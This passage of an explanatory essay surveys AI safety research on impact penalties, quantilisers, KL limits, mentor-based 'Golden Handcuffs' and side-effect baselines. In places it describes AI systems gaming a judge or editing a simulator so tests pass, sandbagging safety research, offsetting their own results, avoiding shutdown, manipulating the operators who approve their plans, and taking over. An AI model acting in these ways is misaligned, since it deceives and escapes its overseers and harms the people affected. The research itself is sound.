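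Whether this is enough depends on timing. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period in which AIs are capable enough to make the world much safer but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He isn't sure there will be one. An AI that can help enough may already be able to take over, or progress may be so fast that the period ends almost at once. People may also fail to get good work out of the AI because they can't judge the work or because the AI deliberately does safety research badly.

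Critics of pivotal acts often compare AI with other complex systems. One pointed out that a SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor. But nuclear plants get most of their safety from many layers of ordinary protection. A defender of pivotal acts replied that AI is too new for such comparisons to show much, and that defenders as capable as their attackers can still lose if attacking is easier than defending. Another participant worried that many vaguely helpful plans might not be enough even when combined. Nobody in this exchange had a way to measure how much protection the small contributions would provide together.

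Even if Carlsmith is right, his argument supports something closer to Turner's limit on power than to Armstrong and Levinstein's limit on change. An AI in the sweet spot may change the world a great deal, as long as it has no way to take control. Carlsmith would rely on outside precautions such as monitoring, rather than on a penalty in the AI's goal.

### The pressure to loosen a limit

An impact limit also has to survive competition between the companies that use it. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who answered Turner's question, imagined giving people a slider from "safety" to "capability" and then trying to persuade them to keep it near the safety end. He thought this was a bad situation. He considered it better to have a theory that gives the best setting, and better still to have a method in which a safer AI is also more useful. As a fallback he preferred mild optimisation, which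 limits how hard the AI searches for a good plan.

Turner similarly told Filan (2021) on AXRP that even if researchers got the "impact knob" right, companies would feel pressure to turn it up a little further than their rivals. Because each company decides for itself, the outcome depends on the most reckless one, and Turner expected someone to turn the knob too far.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten companies each have a 5% chance per year of setting the limit dangerously loose, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, in the first year and about 79% within three years. Competition would probably make this worse, because one company's looser limit gives the others a reason to loosen theirs.

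Any safety measure that takes time or money faces some competitive pressure. An impact limit faces more than most, because loosening it is the most direct way to get more work out of the AI. Christiano said in an interview that competitive pressure is, in some sense, "the only reason there's a problem". He wants aligned AI to perform about as well as unaligned AI, so that people can hold their own against a smaller group that uses unaligned AI freely. A tight impact limit that only careful companies adopt would not meet that goal.

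The obvious remedy is a limit that applies to everyone. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that in 2026 the AI company Anthropic called for an option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. Carlsmith's later essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls creating such an option "building the brakes" and argues that the option is worth having even for people who don't yet want to use it.

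American competition law may prevent AI companies from agreeing on shared restrictions. Lawfare explains that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. If a court treated the pause as a restriction on output, it would be illegal whatever its purpose. A private agreement to keep every company's impact limit tight might raise the same problem, which is a reason for governments to set the limit.

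Companies might resist restrictions less if the restrictions cost them less. *Keep The Future Human* proposes caps on computing power to prevent superintelligence, and predicts that the "Tool AI" still allowed would be an enormous industry. That seems plausible, but commercial success wouldn't show that these tools could do the protective work Christiano has in mind, so the caps themselves would still have to prevent the dangerous AI.

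### Why Turner continued

Turner had asked the 2019 question after a grant-maker recommended funding the research but doubted it would bring much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. Turner came to share some of this doubt, and by 2021 was no longer very excited about using impact measures on powerful AI, though such measures might still stop an ordinary robot from breaking things.

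Turner's main reason for continuing was "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. People used to argue about whether AIs would seek power by pointing out that chimpanzees don't try to take over the planet. After working on AUP, Turner could instead ask precisely whether, for most reward functions, the best policies lead to states with high power. Each failure of AUP's formulas was also useful because it revealed another way an incentive to gain power could remain despite a penalty meant to remove it.

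## The case for limiting how hard an agent optimises

An agent with an impact penalty still searches as hard as it can for the plan with the highest total score. Advocates of mild optimisation see this search as the main danger, so they would limit how hard the agent searches.

Demski gave several reasons for this view when he answered Turner's question about pessimism. An impact penalty still puts a lot of optimisation pressure on a measure that isn't exactly what people want. When researchers patch a flaw in the measure, the agent may move to the nearest plan that the patch doesn't cover. Demski had seen this happen with some proposed measures, and thought it was a reason to worry even about a measure with no known flaw.

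A faulty penalty can also make an agent worse than it would be with no penalty. Without the penalty, Arbital's agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as it saved would have no reason to kill them. A mild optimiser may instead cause a disaster through negligence, whereas a low-impact agent would try hard to avoid one. Demski thought negligence was the easier problem to solve, but he doubted that anyone could be confident in either approach while people understand so little about what human preferences are.

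### Why searching harder can give a worse result

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand, in which a language model has three possible answers to a question. Each answer's score depends 60% on how acceptable it really is and 40% on something irrelevant, such as a confident tone.

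| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The score ranks the two common answers correctly, giving the better answer, A, a higher score than B. But an agent that maximises the score always gives answer C, which is the worst. Average acceptability falls from 0.74, when the model answers normally, to 0.40.

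A less thorough search does better. Suppose the agent picks at random from the best-scoring half of the model's answers. It then gives C 4% of the time and A the rest, for an average of 0.88. If it picks from the best-scoring tenth, the average is 0.80. If it picks from the best-scoring 2%, it always gives C, and the average is 0.40 again.

The same thing happens in working systems. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that automatically revised a language model's instructions to raise its scores from an automated judge. One revision raised the share of explanations that passed the judge's check from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly by adopting vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the model's reports of defects were no more accurate than before.

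### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this kind of limited selection into a formal method in 2015. A quantiliser works as follows:

1. It starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible plan. For example, this could be how likely a team of human researchers would be to propose the plan.
2. It ranks the plans by score.
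3. It keeps the best-scoring plans, up to a fraction q of the total probability.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

The quantiliser imitates the researchers when q = 1, and its choice approaches the highest-scoring plan they could propose as q approaches zero.

Write D(a) for the base probability of plan a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantiliser picks it. The plans it keeps have a total base probability of q, so it has to divide each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. It never picks any of the others. (A plan on the borderline may be only partly included, which makes its probability lower.) So for every plan,

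Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Quantilisation makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, however high the plan's score. Expected harm is the sum of each plan's probability times the harm it does, so it also grows by a factor of at most 1/q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the limit as 10 times the base distribution's expected harm for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. Taylor also proved that quantilisation achieves the highest expected score of any method that keeps to this limit.

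A quantiliser's designers need a base distribution in which catastrophes are very rare, but they don't have to define impact or recognise a catastrophe. Plans that people would propose are a natural choice because they already reflect what people care about. In MIRI's example, an AI could reduce cancer rates by giving people some other fatal disease. Researchers would almost never propose this, so a quantiliser is unlikely to choose it, even if the plan scores highly on a badly written goal.

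### Equally rare catastrophes and breakthroughs

Suppose the researchers would propose the replicator with probability one in a million. A quantiliser with q = 0.001 would then pick it with probability at most one in a thousand. That is still an alarming risk of killing everyone, so the designers would want a larger q or a safer base distribution.

The same limit applies to beneficial actions. If the researchers would come up with a particular breakthrough cure once in a million attempts, the quantiliser also picks it at most once in a thousand. Making q smaller raises both limits. If the cure and the replicator both score highly enough for the quantiliser to keep them, it is equally likely to pick either, because it doesn't change their relative odds.

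A quantiliser does much better if the cure is the more ordinary idea. Suppose researchers would propose the worldwide cure once in a thousand attempts and the replicator once in a million, and no other plan scores as high. With q = 0.001001, the quantiliser keeps only these two plans, picking the cure 99.9% of the time and the replicator 0.1%.

Quantilisation can permit actions that change the world enormously. Instead of the separation condition, it requires that people would propose the wanted plan far more often than a high-scoring catastrophic one. A global vaccination campaign probably meets this condition, but a cure that depends on an idea no human would ever have does not. Such ideas are a large part of why people want very capable AI. MIRI acknowledges that this approach reduces "both the benefits and the risks" of AI.

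The designers could improve the odds by choosing a better base distribution. A hundred experts with ten years to think would propose good cures more often than one expert with an afternoon, and might not propose catastrophic plans any more often. But somebody has to produce or predict the experts' plans, and predicting them accurately may require a powerful AI.

The limit also weakens if the agent makes many choices in a row. Suppose a catastrophe requires three unusual steps, and people would take each with a probability of 1%, so the probability of all three is one in a million. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 that chooses each step separately could take each with a probability of 10%, which raises the probability of all three to one in a thousand. It can avoid this by choosing a whole plan in advance, but then it can't revise the plan when something unexpected happens. Taylor found that ordinary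 quantilisers do badly in repeated games.

### What a quantiliser can guarantee

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, examines when quantilising beats both imitation and full optimisation. Carey splits the true value of a plan into an explicit part U, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit part I, which they left out. Suppose that I is never positive and averages no worse than −k over the plans people would choose. The expected true value of a quantiliser is then at least

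(expected U of the quantiliser) − k/q

With k = 0.01 and q = 0.1, for example, the harm the designers left out of the explicit goal averages at most 0.1. If the quantiliser gains more than 0.1 on that goal, the gain is sure to outweigh the harm on average. Taylor's proofs imply that no other method has a better worst case under these assumptions.

The guarantee disappears if the part left out can be either enormously good or enormously bad. Suppose half of people's plans have a hidden benefit worth a million and the other half have a hidden harm of the same size. People do fine on average, but a quantiliser might keep only the harmful plans. Carey proves that in such cases only pure imitation provides any guarantee.

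*When to use quantilization* argues that this is the realistic assumption for a fully autonomous AI, since its actions could have complicated effects that last indefinitely. For narrower tasks, quantilisation might work if outperforming people by a modest factor is enough, if the designers' goal and people's behaviour together reflect everything important, and if the AI doesn't make huge unseen benefits rarer. The last condition is easy to overlook, and a quantiliser could violate it by no longer doing something that people do for good reasons they never wrote down.

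Carey also tested quantilisers in three simple simulations. In one, an agent is supposed to drive a car out of a valley but is scored for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot is scored for leaning forward, so it can do well by falling over. In the third, a pinball game, an agent can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points forever. Agents that fully optimised the score exploited the flaw in every case, and quantilisers that learned from human play did better.

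Imitation was harder to beat. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 clearly outperformed imitation with the hopping robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and in pinball. The theory offered a guarantee only in pinball. The quantilisers were only approximate, because they had to learn the base distribution from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

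AI companies already use a related restriction when they train language models. They reward the model for good answers but penalise it for moving too far from a base policy, usually the model as it was before this training. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(a) × log(P(a)/D(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the trained model takes action a, and D(a) is the probability under the base policy. If the model acts exactly like the base policy, the divergence is zero. If half the time it does something the base policy would do once in a million times, and otherwise acts like the base policy, the divergence is about 6.2 (using natural logarithms), so a limit of 1 would rule this out.

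A simpler way to stay close to the base model is to have it write n answers and return the one with the highest score. Wahi cites a proof that this keeps the divergence below log n, or about 6.9 for a thousand answers. But Wahi also shows that distance alone doesn't determine how dangerous a policy is. A model may move far from the base model while the score remains accurate, or move only slightly and exploit an error in the score. The error in scoring answer C in the earlier example is close to the base model in this sense, because the base model already gives that answer 2% of the time.

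Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found a further problem when the base policy only imitates people the designers trust. The imitator has no data on what these people do in completely new situations, so it has to give a small but real probability to some actions that they would never take. The agent can then make these actions much more likely without moving far from the imitator.

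Cohen and colleagues prove that when something unprecedented happens, some policy achieves almost the maximum reward while staying close to an idealised imitator, one that considers every possible computer program and favours short ones. How close the policy stays depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the goal and the new event. A dangerous policy can have a short description, such as "seize control of the reward and keep it at its maximum".

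Training the imitator on more human behaviour barely helps. It affects the limit only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They also trained an agent that had to stay close to a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the agent exploited this. The results were bad but not catastrophic.

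A quantiliser has the same problem if it learns its base distribution. Suppose people would release the replicator once in a billion times, but in an unfamiliar situation the learned distribution gives a probability of one in a thousand. With q = 0.001, the quantiliser's probability of releasing the replicator could then be as high as 1.

Cohen and colleagues suggest using an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what people would do. They call this principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It would avoid the theoretical problem, but the ideal version takes too much computation to run. An agent that follows the principle would also depend on people's help in the situations people know least about.

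### How much information a safe goal needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that writing a goal that is safe to maximise would take an impractical amount of information. If designers could write such a goal, they would not need to limit the agent's search. The paper studies goals that score outcomes instead of actions, such as a reward for curing cancer by whatever means.

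They define catastrophe differently from most of the other researchers, and the loss doesn't have to be permanent. Their definition compares two kinds of agent:

- An uninformed agent knows nothing about the world or what people want. For example, an untrained robot will probably fall over and lie there. The best expected value such an agent can achieve is V₀, which is roughly the value of the world as it is now.
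- A capable agent with an unrelated goal understands the world but maximises something that has nothing to do with what people want. It may rearrange the world completely. Marklund and colleagues assume that the expected value is then close to zero, even with the best such goal.

A catastrophe is any performance below a threshold V† that lies between these two levels.

In one of their examples, an AI maintains the software that runs an electricity grid, and its goal is to have few outages and pass simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself, so the AI loosens the limits that trigger a shutdown and edits the simulator so the tests still pass. These changes could cause a huge blackout. By contrast, an AI that acted at random would struggle even to get a software change accepted.

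Theorem 1 gives the least information about people's preferences that a goal must contain if a capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ v)

The term v is the expected value under the unrelated goal plus half its standard deviation. The KL term compares two biased coins, one with probability V† of landing heads and the other with probability v, and it grows as v approaches zero. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might be, and p is the highest of these chances. Roughly, the goal has to specify an acceptable outcome and about 1/p alternatives in case that outcome turns out to be impossible.

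The size of the result depends heavily on these numbers. If V† is 0.5 and v is 0.01, the KL term is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the goal needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photograph. Marklund and colleagues expect the goal to need far more. They suggest that specifying one outcome for the software agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

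But the KL term depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are, and a long description doesn't make an outcome rare. If one outcome in a hundred were acceptable, about seven bits would be enough to pick one out. A terabyte would be necessary only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were acceptable. This might be true, since almost all arrangements of the world's atoms contain no people, but the theorem doesn't show it.

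Theorem 1 also assumes that the agent can infer nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of any other. Under this assumption, an agent that learned that a worldwide cancer cure is good could infer nothing about the value of a world that is the same except that one patient gets the drug a day later. Any AI that learns from examples relies on being able to make such inferences.

Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but the value of one group still gives no information about the value of another. The term p now measures whether the agent can reach any outcome in a group, which can be much easier than reaching a particular one. If a capable agent could nearly always find some way to cure the patients without harming anyone, p would be close to 1 and the list of alternatives would hardly be necessary.

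Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping outcomes might not help much, using the example of a predictable world where an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none. That all-or-none assumption seems wrong for the cancer cure, where the agent can't control every detail but could probably reach some acceptable version. The case for needing an enormous amount of information depends on a fuller treatment of generalisation, which they leave to future work.

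### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capability can make an imperfect goal useful. In Theorem 3, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", the agent chooses policies to maximise

λ × (expected score on the stated goal) − (KL divergence from a starting distribution)

Here λ is optimisation pressure. Increasing it loosens the restriction, whereas increasing the penalty strength μ tightens it. The starting distribution is uniform over the best uninformed policies, so an agent under almost no pressure achieves about V₀.

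The theorem applies if there is some chance that these starting policies differ in true value. In that case, some goal and some λ make the agent do better than V₀, however little information the designers can provide. For very small λ, the improvement is roughly λ times the covariance between the stated score and the true value, which measures how far they rise and fall together. So a goal even slightly better than random helps when λ is small enough.

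The three answers in the earlier example show the same pattern, with the language model's usual behaviour as the starting distribution:

| λ | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.43 |

A little pressure makes the agent choose A over B, and a lot makes it choose C.

The theorem proves that some improvement exists, but it could be as small as making the world one billionth better. The theorem also gives designers no method for finding the right goal or the right λ. Marklund and colleagues write that constraining capabilities the right amount "yields valuable outcomes", which is more than the theorem establishes if "valuable" means something on the scale of a cure for cancer. They acknowledge that the constraint limits how much value an AI can produce. They suggest letting the AI keep learning what people want while it works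 as a possible way round this limit, but their theorems only cover goals that designers fix in advance.

### Golden Handcuffs

A different approach lets an agent optimise freely in familiar situations but has it hand over control in new ones. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) give the agent one or more mentors, who can be people or trusted AI systems. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes a reward of −L is possible, where L is a very large number. An agent used to good rewards therefore sees little to gain and a great deal to lose from trying something new.

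At each step, the agent estimates the average future reward it could get by acting as well as possible. If the estimate is −1 or lower, a mentor acts instead. Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them, but less often over time. By the millionth step, the chance of a random takeover starting is 1%. When no mentor is in control, the agent does whatever it expects to earn the most reward.

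New situations lower the estimate because the agent considers every theory of the world that a computer program could express, and gives more weight to simple ones. One such theory is that everything will go on as before until someone releases a self-copying microbe, after which every reward will be −L. No past experience can refute this if nobody has ever released one. If L is 999,999, the agent only has to give such theories a total probability of two in a million for its estimate to fall to −1:

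1 − 1,000,000 × 0.000002 = −1

Ebtekar and Cohen use this to prove a safety guarantee. Let E be any type of event that a program could recognise from the record of the agent's actions and observations, and let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own choices will never cause E before a mentor has caused it.

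This has an advantage over a penalty on foreseen harm. The agent doesn't have to predict that the replicator will start eating healthy tissue in ten years, because releasing a self-copying microbe is already new. The designers also don't have to list the dangerous events in advance. However, the guarantee only covers events that are simple enough to recognise, and each extra bit in the shortest program doubles the L required. It also depends on the mentors never causing a catastrophe.

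The agent can be at least as capable as its mentors at ordinary work. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually matches or outperforms the best mentor at almost every step, as long as the agent gives that mentor enough chances to take over. It could probably run a drug factory better than any human manager by doing familiar things more efficiently.

The restriction may block beneficial actions that no mentor has taken, because the agent treats good and bad novelty alike. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that it may prevent the agent from achieving outcomes that require superhuman performance beyond any mentor's ability. The restriction could allow a breakthrough that no short program could recognise, but it could also allow an equally complicated catastrophe.

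For simple events, even one demonstration may not be enough. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent can cause the nth occurrence of E only if

n × (log₂(n + 1))² > L / 2^(K(E) + C)

If L is a thousand times the minimum for the guarantee, n must be at least 37, so the mentors must cause the first 36 occurrences. This might be acceptable for a new kind of operation, which surgeons could perform 36 times before the AI took over. But an asteroid that will arrive only once must be deflected the first time, so the mentors would have to take the decisive step themselves, though the AI could still do any familiar work leading up to it.

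The agent also cannot be built exactly, because no computer can consider every possible program. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate it. They also warn that the agent might create a successor that lacks the restriction, and that a mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

More capable or more adventurous mentors would allow more novel benefits, if someone could show they were safe. But if people can't cure cancer themselves, a mentor that can may have to be another powerful AI, and its designers would need some other way to make it safe.

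## Can wanted consequences be separated from unwanted ones?

Any limit on an AI's impact has to allow some consequences of an action while blocking others that follow from the same action. Arbital illustrates this with an AI that has to paint every car in a city pink. The owners will notice and some will be furious, but nobody wants the AI to stop them from noticing. If the paint is made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves and kill a few bystanders, the AI should have prevented that.

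Size alone doesn't separate wanted consequences from unwanted ones. According to Arbital, a cancer cure should count as low-impact even though hospitals lose income and the world's population rises, while a reactor shutdown that releases radioactivity should count as high-impact. But a worldwide cure changes far more lives than a leak at one plant. People distinguish the two cases by which outcome they like, and a value-neutral measure can't use that information. Shah's conflict between neutrality, safety and usefulness is hardest to avoid here.

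### Exempting what follows from the task

A designer might exempt everything the completed task goes on to cause. Arbital objects that this allows too much, because the replicating paint also completes the task.

Lindner and colleagues suggest a more careful version for tasks with a definite goal state. It uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it causes. The AI must not undo anything the goal state causes, but it may clean up the other effects of its work.

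This gives the right result for the paint. The owners notice because the cars are pink, but the paint replicates because of how it is made, so the exemption doesn't cover the replication. It also gives the right result for the cancer plans. The population grows because nobody has cancer, whereas the microbe would eat healthy tissue whether or not there had been any tumours.

The graph gives the wrong result for the reactor. Nuclear fuel stays hot long after a shutdown, and the cooling pumps may have been running on the reactor's own electricity. If they stop, the fuel can melt and leak. Because the goal state, "the reactor is off", causes the leak, the AI would have to leave the leak alone. The graph is useful for separating the effects of the method from the effects of achieving the goal, but achieving the goal can also cause harm.

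Arbital considers another neutral rule, which allows whatever effects most ways of doing the task would have. An AI painting a car could let the owner notice, since most ways of painting it have that effect, but couldn't destroy the world, since few do. The result depends on how someone decides to count the ways, and there may be more possible designs for pink nanomachines than recipes for ordinary paint. In the reactor example, the rule would allow the release of a typical amount of radiation, though people want the AI to try hard to prevent a leak. The rule would also penalize a vaccine that spreads from person to person, even if people chose it for that reason.

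### Undoing the benefit

Without an exemption for wanted consequences, a low-impact agent has a reason to reverse its own success, which researchers call offsetting. In an extreme example from Arbital, an AI cures cancer and then kills as many people as it saved. In a milder example, an AI makes people's cars pink and then obscures their vision so that they can't see the cars.

Penalizing an AI's impact can give it an incentive to act well beyond its task. If impact is the distance between the actual world and one in which the AI did nothing, the AI can lower its penalty by bringing the two closer. In one example on Arbital, an AI alters its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had stayed idle. In another, an AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies on its expected course. An AI that expects further tasks might use its first task to set up a weather-control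 system so that its later actions won't disturb the weather.

### Three baselines on one errand

How much an agent gains by offsetting depends on the baseline. Suppose a robot's owner is ill and sends it to the pharmacy for medicine. The robot earns its reward when it hands over the medicine, and she recovers if she keeps the medicine. A visitor will eat a sandwich that is on the table. The robot has to open the front door to get out, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot should leave the sandwich alone, close the door and let her keep the medicine.

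Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe the door and the vase, along with a similar case about a person eating sushi. To compare baselines, look at three facts: whether the sandwich is eaten, whether the vase is broken and whether the owner is well. Two of the baselines add a point for each fact that differs at the end of the day:

- In the starting state, the sandwich is whole, the vase is intact and the owner is ill.
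- In the world where the robot never acted, the visitor has eaten the sandwich, the vase is intact and the owner is ill.

The third baseline, which AUP uses, is inaction from the present step. Each time the robot acts, it forecasts the results and adds a point for each fact that would differ if it did nothing from then on.

| What the robot does | Starting state | Never acted | Inaction from the present step |
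|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as it should | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Leaves the door open | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Takes the sandwich from the visitor | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Takes the medicine back after its reward | 1 | 0 | 4 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the robot can avoid losing a point by taking the sandwich away. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, which means departing from the default for a purpose other than the task. DeepMind's *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports interference in the sushi test. The starting-state baseline does, however, give the robot a reason to close the door.

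Comparing with a world where the robot never acted removes its reason to interfere with the visitor, who eats the sandwich in that world too. The robot still has a reason to close the door. But it can now reduce its penalty to zero by taking the medicine back after earning its reward.

Measuring against inaction from the present step removes that incentive, as it did for the robot that rescued a vase from a conveyor belt. But once the robot opens the door, the default outcome is a broken vase. The robot has already lost a point for opening the door and would lose another for closing it, so it scores best by leaving it open.

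Comparing the real world with one where the AI never acted also becomes stranger as time passes. Ten years after a cancer cure, that world lacks millions of people who are alive in the real one. *Low impact agency* warns that reversing old changes can do severe harm, because people have since made decisions based on them.

### Repairing the baseline

Krakovna and colleagues prefer the never-acted baseline and rely on the task reward to stop bad offsetting. The robot would earn a reward at every step while its owner has the medicine, instead of once at the handover. If it took the medicine back, it would lose future rewards.

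Lindner and colleagues see three problems with this. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore harm that comes with the completed task. Some tasks have no clear end point. And an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing its work has a reason to avoid being switched off.

The proposal is also harder to apply to a cancer cure than to an errand. When Filan raised this on AXRP, Krakovna agreed that it is difficult to specify all the good effects of achieving such a goal and to separate them from side effects.

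Krakovna also mentioned restarting the baseline when the agent completes its task. For the errand, this seems to give the right result in every row. Until the handover, a missing sandwich or an open door counts against the robot, and afterwards the owner's recovery is part of the default. But the penalty at the handover has to include a forecast, or the robot could leave the door open and restart the baseline before the wind arrives. Krakovna called the idea "a bit hacky" and regarded the choice of baseline as an open problem that might not have an elegant answer.

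### Preserving future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues also propose a way to decide what counts as damage. A broken vase matters because someone may later want to put flowers in it. Their agent therefore earns an extra reward for staying able to do tasks that people might set in the future. The value of each possible task is

γ^max(n, n′)

where n is the number of steps the agent would need from where it is now, and n′ is the number it would need if it had done nothing so far. If it can't do the task at all, the value is zero.

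Suppose γ is 0.99 and putting flowers in the vase takes five steps in both cases. The task is then worth 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, but it is worth nothing if the robot breaks the vase. Putting the sandwich in the fridge is worth nothing whatever the robot does, because the visitor eats the sandwich by default. The robot therefore gains nothing by taking the sandwich away.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that this reward alone never makes interfering better than following the default, provided that nothing happens by chance. When chance is involved, the right comparison is less clear. If a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over the vase, the robot should let the visitor do so in the cases where it would happen, and avoid breaking the vase itself in the others. To do this, the robot would have to know how the visitor would have behaved, which is possible in a simulation but not in a real house.

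In small grid worlds, an exact version of the method avoided both interference and side effects, but it ran out of memory on the largest puzzle, which had three boxes to push. On that puzzle, a neural-network approximation caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

The method looks fairly promising for a cancer cure, because people who are well can do most of what they could do when ill. But it leaves a small incentive to offset the cure. If a patient would be ill by default, the future task "this patient is ill" is worth 1. If the AI has cured the patient and would need three steps to make them ill again, the task is worth only 0.97. The method gives every possible state equal weight, including states that nobody wants. Learning the weights from people could help but, as with relative reachability, the measure would then no longer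 be neutral.

### Permitting listed effects

The most direct way to use human judgement is to list the effects that the AI is allowed to have. Arbital suggests that a task may have only a few effects that need permission. For a cancer cure, the designers could permit the effects that people notice they feel healthier and that more people are alive and using resources. The AI would then minimise all other effects.

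A list of permitted effects forbids anything the designers forget to include. This seems safer than listing forbidden harms, but it can be dangerous if the designers forget an acceptable effect that the AI is able to offset. For example, if they don't permit hospitals to lose income, an AI that cures cancer has a reason to keep hospitals' income up, perhaps by making people ill in some other way.

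The wording matters too, because "more people are alive" covers both patients who survive cancer and people whom the AI breeds in a laboratory. No list includes benefits that nobody expected. For example, the AI in Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant might find a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. People would want the AI to use it, but an impact penalty discourages this.

### Learning from the world people have made

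Designers may not have to write down everything people want, because the world already contains evidence of it. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine a robot that enters a room where Alice has been living and finds an unbroken vase. If Alice didn't care about vases, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot infers that she does.

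The method considers many possible sets of preferences θ and chooses the one that makes the present state s₀ most likely:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(history | θ), over all histories that end in s₀

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Alice has a 50% chance of breaking the vase on each trip across the room if she doesn't care about it, and a 1% chance if she does. After ten trips, the chance that the vase is intact is about 0.1% if she doesn't care and 90% if she does, so an intact vase is strong evidence that she cares.

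Unlike an impact penalty, the method can recognise side effects that people want. In one test, a toy train needs a fresh battery to keep running. The room used to have two spare batteries and now has one, and the train still works. The robot's stated task is only to go to a purple door. Robots with impact penalties didn't use the last battery, because doing so counted as a side effect, and the train stopped. The robot that learned from the state of the room put the battery in the train. The later version in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) behaved the same way on these tests.

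But the method learns nothing about harms that people have never had the chance to cause. In another test, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. It would have been intact whatever she wanted, so the robot inferred almost nothing and broke it. (When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered more routes and spared the vase.)

The cancer replicator is like the distant vase: nobody has ever been able to release such a microbe, so their not having done so is little evidence of whether people would mind. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen. People want it in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so an AI using the method wouldn't infer that they want it. Shah and colleagues note that this matters little for household robots but may matter for more capable AI.

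The inferred preferences also tend to favour keeping things as they are, while a task usually requires change. Shah and colleagues add the inferred preferences to the task's objective, with a weight that someone has to choose. For a cure that changes the world, choosing that weight raises the same problem as choosing the penalty strength μ.

### Asking an operator about the largest effects

Arbital suggests a way to use impact measures that can't identify good effects. The AI would list a plan's effects in order of size, and its operators would decide which ones are acceptable. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest treating a high impact score as a sign that the designer should give feedback.

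The worldwide cancer cure could be permitted this way. Before carrying out the plan, the AI drafts it and lists its effects, starting with fewer deaths and a larger population, followed by closed cancer wards and higher pension costs. The operators consult whoever they need to and accept these effects, and the AI then carries out the plan while keeping all other effects small. If the AI proposes the replicator, the list starts with the death of all living things, and the operators refuse.

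The cure does not need a lower total score than the replicator here, so the separation condition no longer applies. Instead, every catastrophe must have at least one effect large enough to appear on the list, and the operators must recognise it as bad. This approach relies much less on the measure than the separation condition did, and much more on the operators' judgement.

*Low impact agency* gives some reasons to think that such a measure would be easier to learn than human values. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was high-impact, though not that it was good. The measure can also rely on things people don't care about in themselves, such as whether the Moon is still there, because if it disappeared, much else would probably have changed too. And designers can let the measure err on the side of caution. These are good reasons to trust the measure to flag large effects,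 but not to approve the cure on its own, because everyone would agree that the cure has a large impact.

Operators can judge only the consequences on the list. If the AI forecasts only five years ahead, the replicator again looks slightly better than the drug, and a sensible operator might well prefer it. A list can also be too long to read, and a catastrophe made of thousands of small changes might have no entry near the top.

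An AI that needs approval may also try to influence the people who give it. Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* points out that an AI whose goal involves dealing with its users has a reason by default to influence them, because it will expect to succeed more often if they give it easier instructions. Arbital adds that if programmers can permit certain effects, the AI must neither want them to do so nor look for effects they would permit by mistake. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists checking with users among the open problems.

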